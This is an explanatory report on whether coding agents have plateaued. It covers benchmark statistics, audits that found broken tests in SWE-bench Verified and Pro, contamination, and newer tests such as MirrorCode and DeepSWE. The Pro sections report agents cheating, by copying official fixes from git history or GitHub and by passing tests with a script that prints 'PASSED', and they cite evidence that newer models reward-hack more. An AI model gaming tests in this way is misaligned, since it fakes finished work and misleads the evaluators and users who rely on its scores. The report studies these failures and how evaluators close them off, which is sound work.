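# Have coding agents stopped improving? Coding benchmarks, scientific research tasks and measured productivity

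## How coding agents are scored, and what a plateau would mean

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it signals that a software task is finished. The model only produces text, so it relies on a program called a harness, or scaffold, to act on that text. The harness gives the model a set of tools, runs the commands it writes, returns the results, and stops the run if it reaches a time or cost limit. Developers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features and write whole programs. Researchers and AI companies compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. By 2026 the leading agents' scores on the best-known coding benchmarks were clustered near the top of the scale. One interpretation is that coding ability has reached a plateau, but whether that is right depends on how the scores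 are produced and what "plateau" means.

### From a bug report to a percentage

SWE-bench Verified follows the usual procedure for scoring coding agents, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) calls it the most widely used benchmark for agentic coding. Each of its 500 tasks is a problem that someone reported in a real open-source project and that the project's maintainers later fixed. The evaluator gives the agent the report and a copy of the code from before the fix. The agent searches and edits the code, and the evaluator then runs automated tests that the agent has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already passed and should still pass, which catches a repair that breaks something else. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

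Nobody reads the code in this procedure, which keeps grading cheap and repeatable. But a working patch gets the same score however clumsily it is written, and a nearly correct patch gets no credit.

The score also depends on both the model and the harness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that changing only the harness moved the SWE-bench Verified score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Scores that companies report from their own harnesses are therefore not directly comparable.

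Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data, can raise a score above what the agent could achieve without having seen them. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the official fixes are on the open web, where they can be collected as training data. Grading errors usually lower the score. For example, a hidden test may reject a correct solution because it doesn't use the exact name of a new function, even though the bug report never mentioned that name. These errors may not affect all models equally. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* points out that they can penalise better systems and promote weaker ones. The noise ceiling is the highest score that a solver who hasn't seen the fixes could expect given these errors. If 5% of the tasks reject correct work, the ceiling is 95%. A model that has memorised the official fixes can exceed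 it because it knows details such as the unmentioned function name, so a score above the ceiling is a reason to suspect contamination.

### What two points are worth, and what ten are worth

The tasks in even a flawless benchmark are a sample of the similar tasks its makers might have chosen, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score p on n pass-or-fail tasks as √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 76.5% to 83.5%.

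Suppose a rival model scores 82%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, here about 2.5 points. Chance alone would often produce a two-point lead, and with this method a lead needs almost five points to pass the usual 95% test. Miller recommends comparing the models task by task instead. Both attempted the same 500 tasks and will tend to fail the same ones, so only the tasks where their results differ help show which model is better. If their results differ on 30 tasks and the rival solves 20 of those, the standard error of its two-point lead falls to 1.1 points, but the lead is still just short of the 95% threshold. Tasks that come in related groups, such as many bugs from one software project, can increase the standard error. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that correcting for this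 grouping tripled the standard error.

Part of the error comes from the agent's own inconsistency. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings on SWE-bench Verified ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best of a combination's ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. Setting the temperature (which controls randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero did not reduce this variation. One agent solved 63.5% of the tasks on an average attempt, 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and 49.1% in all five. A reported gain of two or three points from a single run may therefore be luck. The spread may be narrower near the top of the scale. The best agent in the experiment averaged about 64%, well below the leaders of 2026, and it was more consistent than the weaker agent whose repeated attempts the paper plots beside it.

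Gains near the top of a benchmark can mean more than they seem to. A rise from 80% to 90% cuts an agent's failures from 100 tasks out of 500 to 50, which leaves half as many mistakes for someone to find and repair. If 5% of the tasks are broken and the agent fails all of those, its genuine failures have dropped by two-thirds, from 15% to 5%. The difference is larger on long jobs. If a job has ten steps, each with an independent chance of success, an agent that succeeds at 80% of steps finishes about 11% of the time, and one that succeeds at 90% finishes about 35% of the time. A company that halved its agent's failure rate every year would report scores of 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%, which would look like a plateau on a chart despite the steady progress.

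### Four claims behind one word

Someone who says that coding has plateaued may mean any of the following:

- Scores have reached a test's ceiling.
- Nobody can tell the best models apart any longer.
- Ability, on some scale without a ceiling, grows more slowly than it did.
- Real work no longer benefits from better models.

None of these implies the others, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim about a ceiling is the easiest to check. Someone has to review the tasks that the best agents still fail and determine whether the agent or the grading is at fault. If it is mostly the grading, the test can no longer measure improvement, and a plateau on it doesn't show that agents have stopped improving. Measuring their ability would then require harder tasks. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argues in its *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that a benchmark is useful even if models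 score 100% on the day it is released, because it quantifies an advance that people had only sensed.

To tell the best models apart statistically, one would run each model repeatedly in the same harness and compare the results task by task on a large set. Few published leaderboards offer such data, so in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used only the scores, for 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and also close to the highest score achievable in practice. If the scores are alike but not near that ceiling, they call it stagnation, which a new type of model may end. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when it is large. Of the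 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which they label high or very high saturation, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or higher.

The "nearly half" figure is less firm than it sounds. The study uses the best observed score as its estimate of the ceiling, so five models that all score 30% can make a benchmark look highly saturated. The index therefore measures how hard it is to tell models apart and gives little evidence about whether they have reached a ceiling. The study also deliberately widens the error term by replacing the number of tasks with its square root, which keeps a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. For a 500-task benchmark with a top score of 82% and a fifth-best of 78%, the index is 0.89 (in the "high" band) with the square root but 0.08 (in the "low" band) with the plain count. In the study's own sensitivity check, using the plain count leaves the ranking of benchmarks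 largely intact (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same band.

Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The saturated share rises from 43% among benchmarks less than two years old to 55% among those older than five, although the trend alone is not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the saturation measure includes an error term that shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Expert-curated benchmarks showed less saturation at comparable ages, but the groups differ in age, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of age and curation. Keeping the test set private made no visible difference, nor did asking for open-ended answers or avoiding templates. The privacy result deserves little weight because only four of the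 60 benchmarks were private.

The top scores on a benchmark can also be close together while models are improving quickly. If five companies each release a much better model in the same month, all five scores may rise and remain as close together as before.

### A scale without equal units

Showing that ability is growing more slowly requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no such scale. A benchmark score can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, because going from 20% to 30% may represent a quite different gain in the ability being tested than going from 80% to 90%.

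Two popular measures have no ceiling at 100%, but Lewis thinks both still have this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. It assumes that the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched, relates ability to score on every benchmark. Lewis argues that without this assumption, the data determine only how the models rank. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Lewis doubts that hours are units of ability, though they are real units. At a 50% success rate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If hours measured ability directly, that one step would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis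 suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. If so, one should use the logarithm of the horizon, which turns the well-known exponential curve into a fairly straight line.

A change of units can make the same progress appear to slow down or speed up, so Lewis's argument weakens claims of a plateau as well as claims of rapid acceleration. He applies it to the acceleration that both ECI and time horizons show in 2024. Around then, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and benchmark makers introduced many tests of multi-step reasoning. If the new tests separate the new models more sharply than the old tests did, both curves would turn upwards even if the underlying pace of progress hadn't changed. Lewis rightly calls this explanation far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit the same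 data.

The argument does not rule out narrower claims about pace. One can report how quickly failures on a fixed set of tasks are falling, or how quickly the length in hours of tasks that agents can finish is growing, but these measurements do not justify a conclusion about how quickly "coding ability" is improving.

The ranking of models holds up despite all this, and Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, thinks rankings were always the main scientific product of benchmarks. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers reused public test sets in ways that statistical theory forbade, and the field advanced anyway. His explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though absolute scores do not. Koyejo's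 *Compass and certificate* gives the standard example. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models kept almost exactly the same order.

Hardt is less confident about language models. Evaluators do not know what a model saw in training, and a worse model may score higher because it was trained more heavily for the test. He proposes training every model on the same practice material before comparing them. Without that step, the best available evidence that models are still improving is a new model outranking its predecessor on several unrelated tests, preferably ones nobody could have prepared it for, though this would not show how large the improvement was.

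### Benefit in real work

Benchmarks can't settle whether better models still help people at work. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign developers' tasks to be done with or without an agent, counts of the software that teams release, and what customers will pay for a better model. Lewis considers such economic measures the least bad available, because people already care about output and money and can interpret them without a theory of intelligence.

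These measures can diverge from test scores. Lewis thinks that agents have already transformed software engineering in a modest sense, while the time-horizon curve stayed on its earlier trend over the same period. Conversely, agents could keep improving at benchmark-type tasks while a team's output stays flat, because the team's bottleneck is reviewing code and deciding what to build. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas in a workplace the goal may shift halfway through and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good.

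## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: two coding tests that were withdrawn

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create, and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July. Both benchmarks are still available, but OpenAI no longer trusts them to measure the strongest models. Most of the faults it found come from the way SWE-bench turns old bug fixes into tasks.

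### How a bug fix becomes a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. Users open an "issue" there to report a bug or request a feature. To resolve it, a developer submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 438,000 lines and the original fix, known as the gold patch, edits 33 lines.

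This method takes little work because the project's users and developers have already written the problem, the answer and the tests. But the people who wrote the tests were checking one particular fix, often after a long discussion, and did not have other solutions in mind. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument. The hidden test passes only if the function issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers chose while discussing the pull request. An agent that sees only the issue cannot know that it should add a warning or how to phrase it.

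OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to remove such tasks. Three of them reviewed each task in a random sample of 1,699, and OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In total, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the sample. It picked 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, along with the reviewers' ratings. Most of the tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour.

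### From 2% to 81%

The scores usually quoted for SWE-bench, which rise from 1.96% in 2023 to 80.9% in early 2026, come from different sets of tasks and very different harnesses.

| Date | Tasks | Model and harness | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench (2,294) | Claude 2, no tools, files chosen by keyword search | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench (2,294) | GPT-4o in Agentless | 16% |
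| August 2024 | Verified (500) | GPT-4o in Agentless | 33.2% |
| February 2026 | Verified (500) | Best model on the official leaderboard, same simple harness for all | 76.8% |
| February 2026 | Verified (500) | Best reported result | 80.9% |

Claude 2, the Anthropic model that scored 1.96%, had to write each whole fix from files that a keyword search had picked out as relevant, and was not working as an agent. At the setting that produced this score, the search found at least one of the files that needed changing in only about a third of the tasks. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, it resolved 4.8% of the tasks.

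The model and harness stayed the same when the score doubled in August 2024. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 16% on the original tasks and 33.2% on Verified, both times using an open-source harness called Agentless. Part of the jump came from Verified's larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible ones. Changing the harness had an even larger effect on scores. On a 300-task subset called SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

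The figures for 2026 also depend on who ran the test. In February the benchmark's maintainers ran current models in a single simple harness, and the leaders scored 76.8%, 75.8%, 75.8% and 75.6% (Willison 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the gaps are too small to rank these models reliably. In the same month Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its own harness, computing environments and token limits, and after this models scored significantly higher (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Even so, better models probably account for most of the rise in scores since 2024, because the best harness of that time got GPT-4 to only 28.3% on the easier Lite tasks.

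### The audit of Verified

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks were the cause. The auditors took 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The auditors concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

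In 49 of the 82, the tests are too narrow, meaning they require a detail of the original fix. The hidden tests for one task, from a code checker called pylint, import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. In another 26, the tests are too wide, meaning they check for behavior the task doesn't describe. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues at once, and the benchmark task describes only one of them but tests all three. The remaining seven have other faults.

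Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Some press reports applied the larger percentage to the whole set, including The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, which said that at least 59.4% of the tasks were flawed. That would be 297 flawed tasks and 203 sound ones, so an agent scoring 80.9% would have had to pass about 200 flawed tasks.

The true share could be higher than 16.4%, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Since o3 usually solved those, their tests must accept some solutions, but they may also accept bad ones, and an audit that starts from failures will not find tests that are too lenient. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks, or 25 to 50, were faulty, well below the 82 now known. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

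If all 82 tasks reject every honest solution, the noise ceiling is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and a score of 80.9% is close to it. However, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered nearly impossible. If those 31 are among the 82, an agent that scored 80.9%, or about 404 passes, could have passed all 31 and solved only 373 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%. It would then have failed 45 tasks that it could fairly be expected to solve. An agent with the same score and no passes on faulty tasks would have solved 97% of the sound ones. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it cannot show how much room for improvement is left.

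OpenAI attributes the surprising passes to memory. One task in Django, a web framework, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and it included one in its solution. A developer who knew Django well might remember the same thing, so this isn't quite cheating, but it means that a model is more likely to pass if it knows how Django's developers later changed the code.

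To see how far such knowledge extended, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on every task in Verified. GPT-5 was given the answers and had up to 15 turns to prompt the other model to reproduce them. Separate judge models rated the replies and checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini wrote out the problem and the fix with the correct line numbers, and Claude quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. This is good evidence that the tasks or their fixes were in the training data. It does not show how much memorization raises scores, because OpenAI published examples rather than a count, and a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted may still solve the bug without relying on memory.

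### A harder successor

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro because its checks had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation than in SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, had released Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages. Verified contains 161 tasks that need a change of only one or two lines. Pro excludes edits that small, and its average fix spans 107 lines in four files.

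To discourage training on the tasks, Scale AI chose open-source projects with "copyleft" licences, which can oblige anyone who distributes a derived work to publish it on the same terms. It also bought private code from startups. There are 731 public tasks and 276 from the startups' code, and Scale AI holds back another 858 to check later whether models have been over-trained on the public ones. In the first results, the leading models did worse on the startup tasks, where none reached 20%. Either unfamiliar code or harder tasks could explain this. All the Pro scores below are for the public set.

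Scale AI also tried to deal with unfair tests in advance. Its staff rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements based on what the tests check, and named the functions the tests would call. Without the requirements and names, GPT-5's score dropped from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions. The additions presumably also help because the agent doesn't have to work out what the users need, which is often a large part of a developer's work.

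According to OpenAI, the best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The lower figure matches what Deng and colleagues report for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, in a run that limited each attempt to 50 turns and two dollars. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under those limits but 41.8% in the paper's main results, which mention no spending limit. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under the limits and 42.7% in the main results, where the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 43.6%. Measured from 43.6%, the rise is still very fast, at 37 points instead of 57.

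The choice of harness kept affecting scores as models improved. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% in a harness with only a command line and 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Switching from the command line to Codex raised the score of the smallest version of the model by almost 15 points.

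### How to pass a broken test

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the audit that ended its support for Pro in July 2026, began with an automated filter. The filter examined the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. Agents built on Codex ran the code and tests for each task, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks, or some 219, were broken. It did not review the other 445 tasks in the same way, so both counts omit any faults that the filter missed.

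A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks means 587 passes. If 219 tasks are broken, 512 are sound, so an agent with that score must have passed at least 75 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. The minimum is 56 using the agents' count of 200 broken tasks, and 105 using the engineers' count of 249.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI counted a task as "broken" if its tests were too strict, but also if they barely checked the requested feature, so that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers saw weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). Even if the model passed all of these tasks, at least 36 passes remain unexplained under the engineers' count and at least 26 under the agents' count.

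*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had given examples of both kinds of fault the day after OpenAI first recommended Pro. The post was based on an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but every test supplies an email address, so none of them checks the new feature. In another, the original developers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the tests enforce the mistake, so an agent that correctly follows the instructions fails.

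An agent can still pass some of the strict tasks without cheating. It may guess the name the developers chose by studying the surrounding code, and reviewers may have called a task broken when it was only unfair. The agent may also know the fix from training. For a long time it could also look the fix up, because the project copies that came with Pro contained the full history, including the later change that fixed the bug. Agents with a command line could search that history and copy the answer. If the harness left the internet connected, they could download the fix from GitHub.

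CAIS caught agents doing both, and it hid the history and blocked GitHub for its own tests. The AI developer Poolside found in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that agents could use the history or the web to cheat on all four agentic benchmarks it ran, and it removed the history where it leaked answers. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, describes a similar change to Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the rating company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied fixes from the history. Published scores on "SWE-bench Pro" therefore come from several versions of the test, and in some of them agents could look up the answers.

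A later Scale AI paper, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), reports that one leading model copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved about two-thirds of those tasks (237). Copying therefore raised its score by up to 114 tasks, or nearly 16 points. Other models copy much less. Claude Opus 5, with internet access, contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 attempts.

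More capable models may also do this more. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that closing these routes hardly changed an older Claude model's score, but lowered a newer one's by many points and that of Cursor's own model by even more. Jain wrote it for Cursor, which has its own coding model and benchmark to promote, so the results need independent confirmation. If this holds generally, part of the rise in Pro scores came from models getting better at finding the answers.

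### What remained after the repairs

Scale AI's new version, released in October 2026, is the best available indication of how well agents do on these tasks when the grading is sound. Dan and colleagues changed 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Together, the changed and discarded tasks make up 66% of the original set, over twice OpenAI's estimate of broken tasks, but many of the changes are minor. In more than half of the 391 repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the files that run and read the tests. In another 119, the repair was usually a short addition to the instructions, stating something the tests already required. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its fix, then had to solve the task from the revised text alone.

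The new procedure also cuts the agent off from the internet and grades its changes in a fresh copy of the project. Under the old procedure, a program could pass without changing the project's source code, by replacing Python, which runs the tests, with a script that printed "PASSED".

Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 resolved 638 of 642 tasks (99.4%). Ten other models scored between 87.2% and 99.1%. The top few scores overlap statistically, so the models have to be compared on a subset of 51 hard tasks. Scores on that subset range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but each task is worth about two percentage points, so the leaders are only a few tasks apart.

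The 99.4% score probably overstates Opus 5's ability a little. Dan and colleagues looked for faulty tasks by studying the failures of Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so a task that was unfair to Opus 5 was more likely to be repaired or removed than one that was unfair to some other model. The revised instructions are also more explicit, and a model without internet access can still use what it remembers from training. But Kimi K3, a Chinese model that played no part in the search for faults, scored 97.5%. Agents can now solve nearly all tasks of this kind, in which the instructions state everything the tests require, which is why scores have stopped rising, at least on Pro.

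### Passing the tests and getting merged

Maintainers who review a pull request look at more than the test results. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of these patches. METR also included 47 of the original human fixes and did not tell the maintainers who had written each one.

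The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had merged all of them, so reviewers evidently often disagree about what is ready to merge. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score, and a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still not be merged, and the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than with automated grading. The standard error of that gap is 2.7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

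Some of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not fix the bug, so tests in Verified can be too lenient as well as too strict.

The reasons for rejection also show progress that the resolve rate does not capture. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the benchmark's tests do not grade. METR's estimates also suggest that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. That result is weak, because the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

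The results also don't show that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after the first review. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and the leading models of late 2026 are several generations newer than those tested. But the study does show that a 60% score doesn't mean 60% of issues were dealt with. METR suggests that this gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI slowed developers down in its earlier study.

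In one of METR's checks, the maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a patch worth merging had failed. This seems to contradict OpenAI, which found faulty tests in most of the tasks it audited, but the samples differ. METR used failures from models going back to 2024, which probably made many genuine mistakes, while OpenAI picked tasks that a stronger model repeatedly failed. The standards also differ, because a patch can fix the bug and still not be fit to merge. As agents improve, they make fewer genuine mistakes, so faulty tests account for more of the remaining failures.

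### Auditing a test one competes on

OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. The Decoder raises the possibility of self-interest, noting that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially open-source models, look better than they are. The timing gives this some support. In February 2026, OpenAI's highest-ranked model was sixth on the official Verified leaderboard with 72.8%, although its best coding model was not listed. OpenAI's first audit also looked only at tasks its own model had trouble with, so it was bound to find mainly faults that lower scores.

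But others have confirmed OpenAI's main finding. The LessWrong author reported serious faults in Pro five months before OpenAI did. Scale AI, which had an interest in defending its own benchmark, repaired or discarded most of it. OpenAI's evidence of memorisation started with its own model. The counts of 82, 200 and 249 broken tasks are harder to verify, because OpenAI has not published a list of which tasks it considers broken and why.

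In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, accepted by the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes a rule to prevent this: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would have to disclose how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume, what precautions were taken against leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would report a separate score for it. OpenAI came close to this in 2024, when it released its reviewers' ratings along with Verified.

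Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it announced a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE, without describing the tasks or giving results for other companies' models. OpenAI's preferred remedy is to have experts write new tasks and keep them private. Keeping tasks private protects a test from contamination, but, as with Expert-SWE, it also means that outsiders can't check the grading.

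An audit trail would ease that problem, but if evaluators published the hidden requirements of a test still in use, the next models might learn them in training. This risk matters much less for the original Verified and Pro, whose answers are already public. If OpenAI released its labels for Pro and a list of the 587 tasks passed, anyone could count exactly how many of those passes were on broken tasks, instead of relying on the minimum of 56 to 105.

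## Longer coding tasks: MirrorCode, FrontierSWE, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench

When agents near the maximum score on a coding benchmark, evaluators usually write a harder one, and by 2026 new tests were appearing every few months. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined the reports that seven AI companies published with 57 flagship models from 2024 to 2026. Only about a third of the agent scores in a report could be compared with those for the same company's previous flagship. The others came from a different benchmark, version, set of tasks or harness. This turnover makes it hard to follow progress over several years, but most of the new tests show that the plateau on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro does not extend to harder work.

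### Rebuilding a program without its source code

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, the agent gets a working program and has to write another that behaves identically. It can run the original with any input and see the output, but it can't read the source code or go online. It also has the documentation and some example tests, which it can use to check its work as often as it likes. The agent has to plan the whole program, whereas fixing a bug in SWE-bench Verified means changing a small part of somebody else's design. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, compression tools and bioinformatics software.

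Each program comes with hundreds to thousands of tests, and the agent's version must print exactly what the original prints. Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. The agent must pass every test to solve the task. Epoch AI grades the code on a separate system without the original program, so the agent's version can't call the original. It also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded. This design avoids the unstated requirements of the SWE-bench tests, because an agent can run the original to see the right output.

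Many coding benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. A cap that low would end most attempts at a large program early, so Epoch AI allowed far more. One run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help.

In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% of tasks solved, followed by GPT-5.5 with 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model reliably rebuilt the smallest programs, and none rebuilt any of the largest. Agents that failed had typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The estimate is retrospective, because the benchmark was first announced in April 2026. If it is right,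 the top score rose from about 30% to 56% in a year.

The result that drew most attention was Opus 4.7's version of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The agent took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or roughly 6 to 49 times as many working hours. The range is wide because nobody timed an engineer doing the job. The best AI versions of gotree failed one of the 2,001 tests, which concerned a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, but the task counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule.

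The programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training and may have memorised some of it. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs the models showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they apparently had memorised. It concludes that memorisation may contribute to the results but does not dominate them.

The scores also depend heavily on the choice of programs and the working conditions. Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard built a similar test, ProgramBench, from 200 programs ranging from a tiny utility to the video software ffmpeg. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that no model had passed all the tests for any program. Opus 4.7, the leader on MirrorCode, passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs. Neither 56% nor 3% measures the share of software that an agent can write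 unaided.

Epoch AI has since changed the conditions for its public leaderboard. It dropped the small programs and now tests models on 15 medium and large ones, each in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and run for up to seven days, so the 19-day run would now exceed the time limit. Epoch AI warns that the new scores cannot be compared directly with the original ones, which covered all 25 programs and came mostly from attempts limited to 1 billion tokens.

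### What replaced SWE-bench Pro

Artificial Analysis, the rating company that had dropped SWE-bench Pro, replaced it with another coding test. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, now supplies the software-engineering results in both its Intelligence Index and its Coding Agent Index. DeepSWE still separated the models, so Artificial Analysis did not need to turn to scientific tasks.

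According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE has 113 tasks set in 91 open-source projects. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models could not memorise or look up an official fix online. In one task, the agent extends a small programming language called ABS so that users can take every second or third element of a list. DeepSWE's instructions are shorter than Pro's, but its solutions need about 5.5 times as much code. Datacurve also wrote the checks by hand to test what the program does, so they accept different ways of building the same feature.

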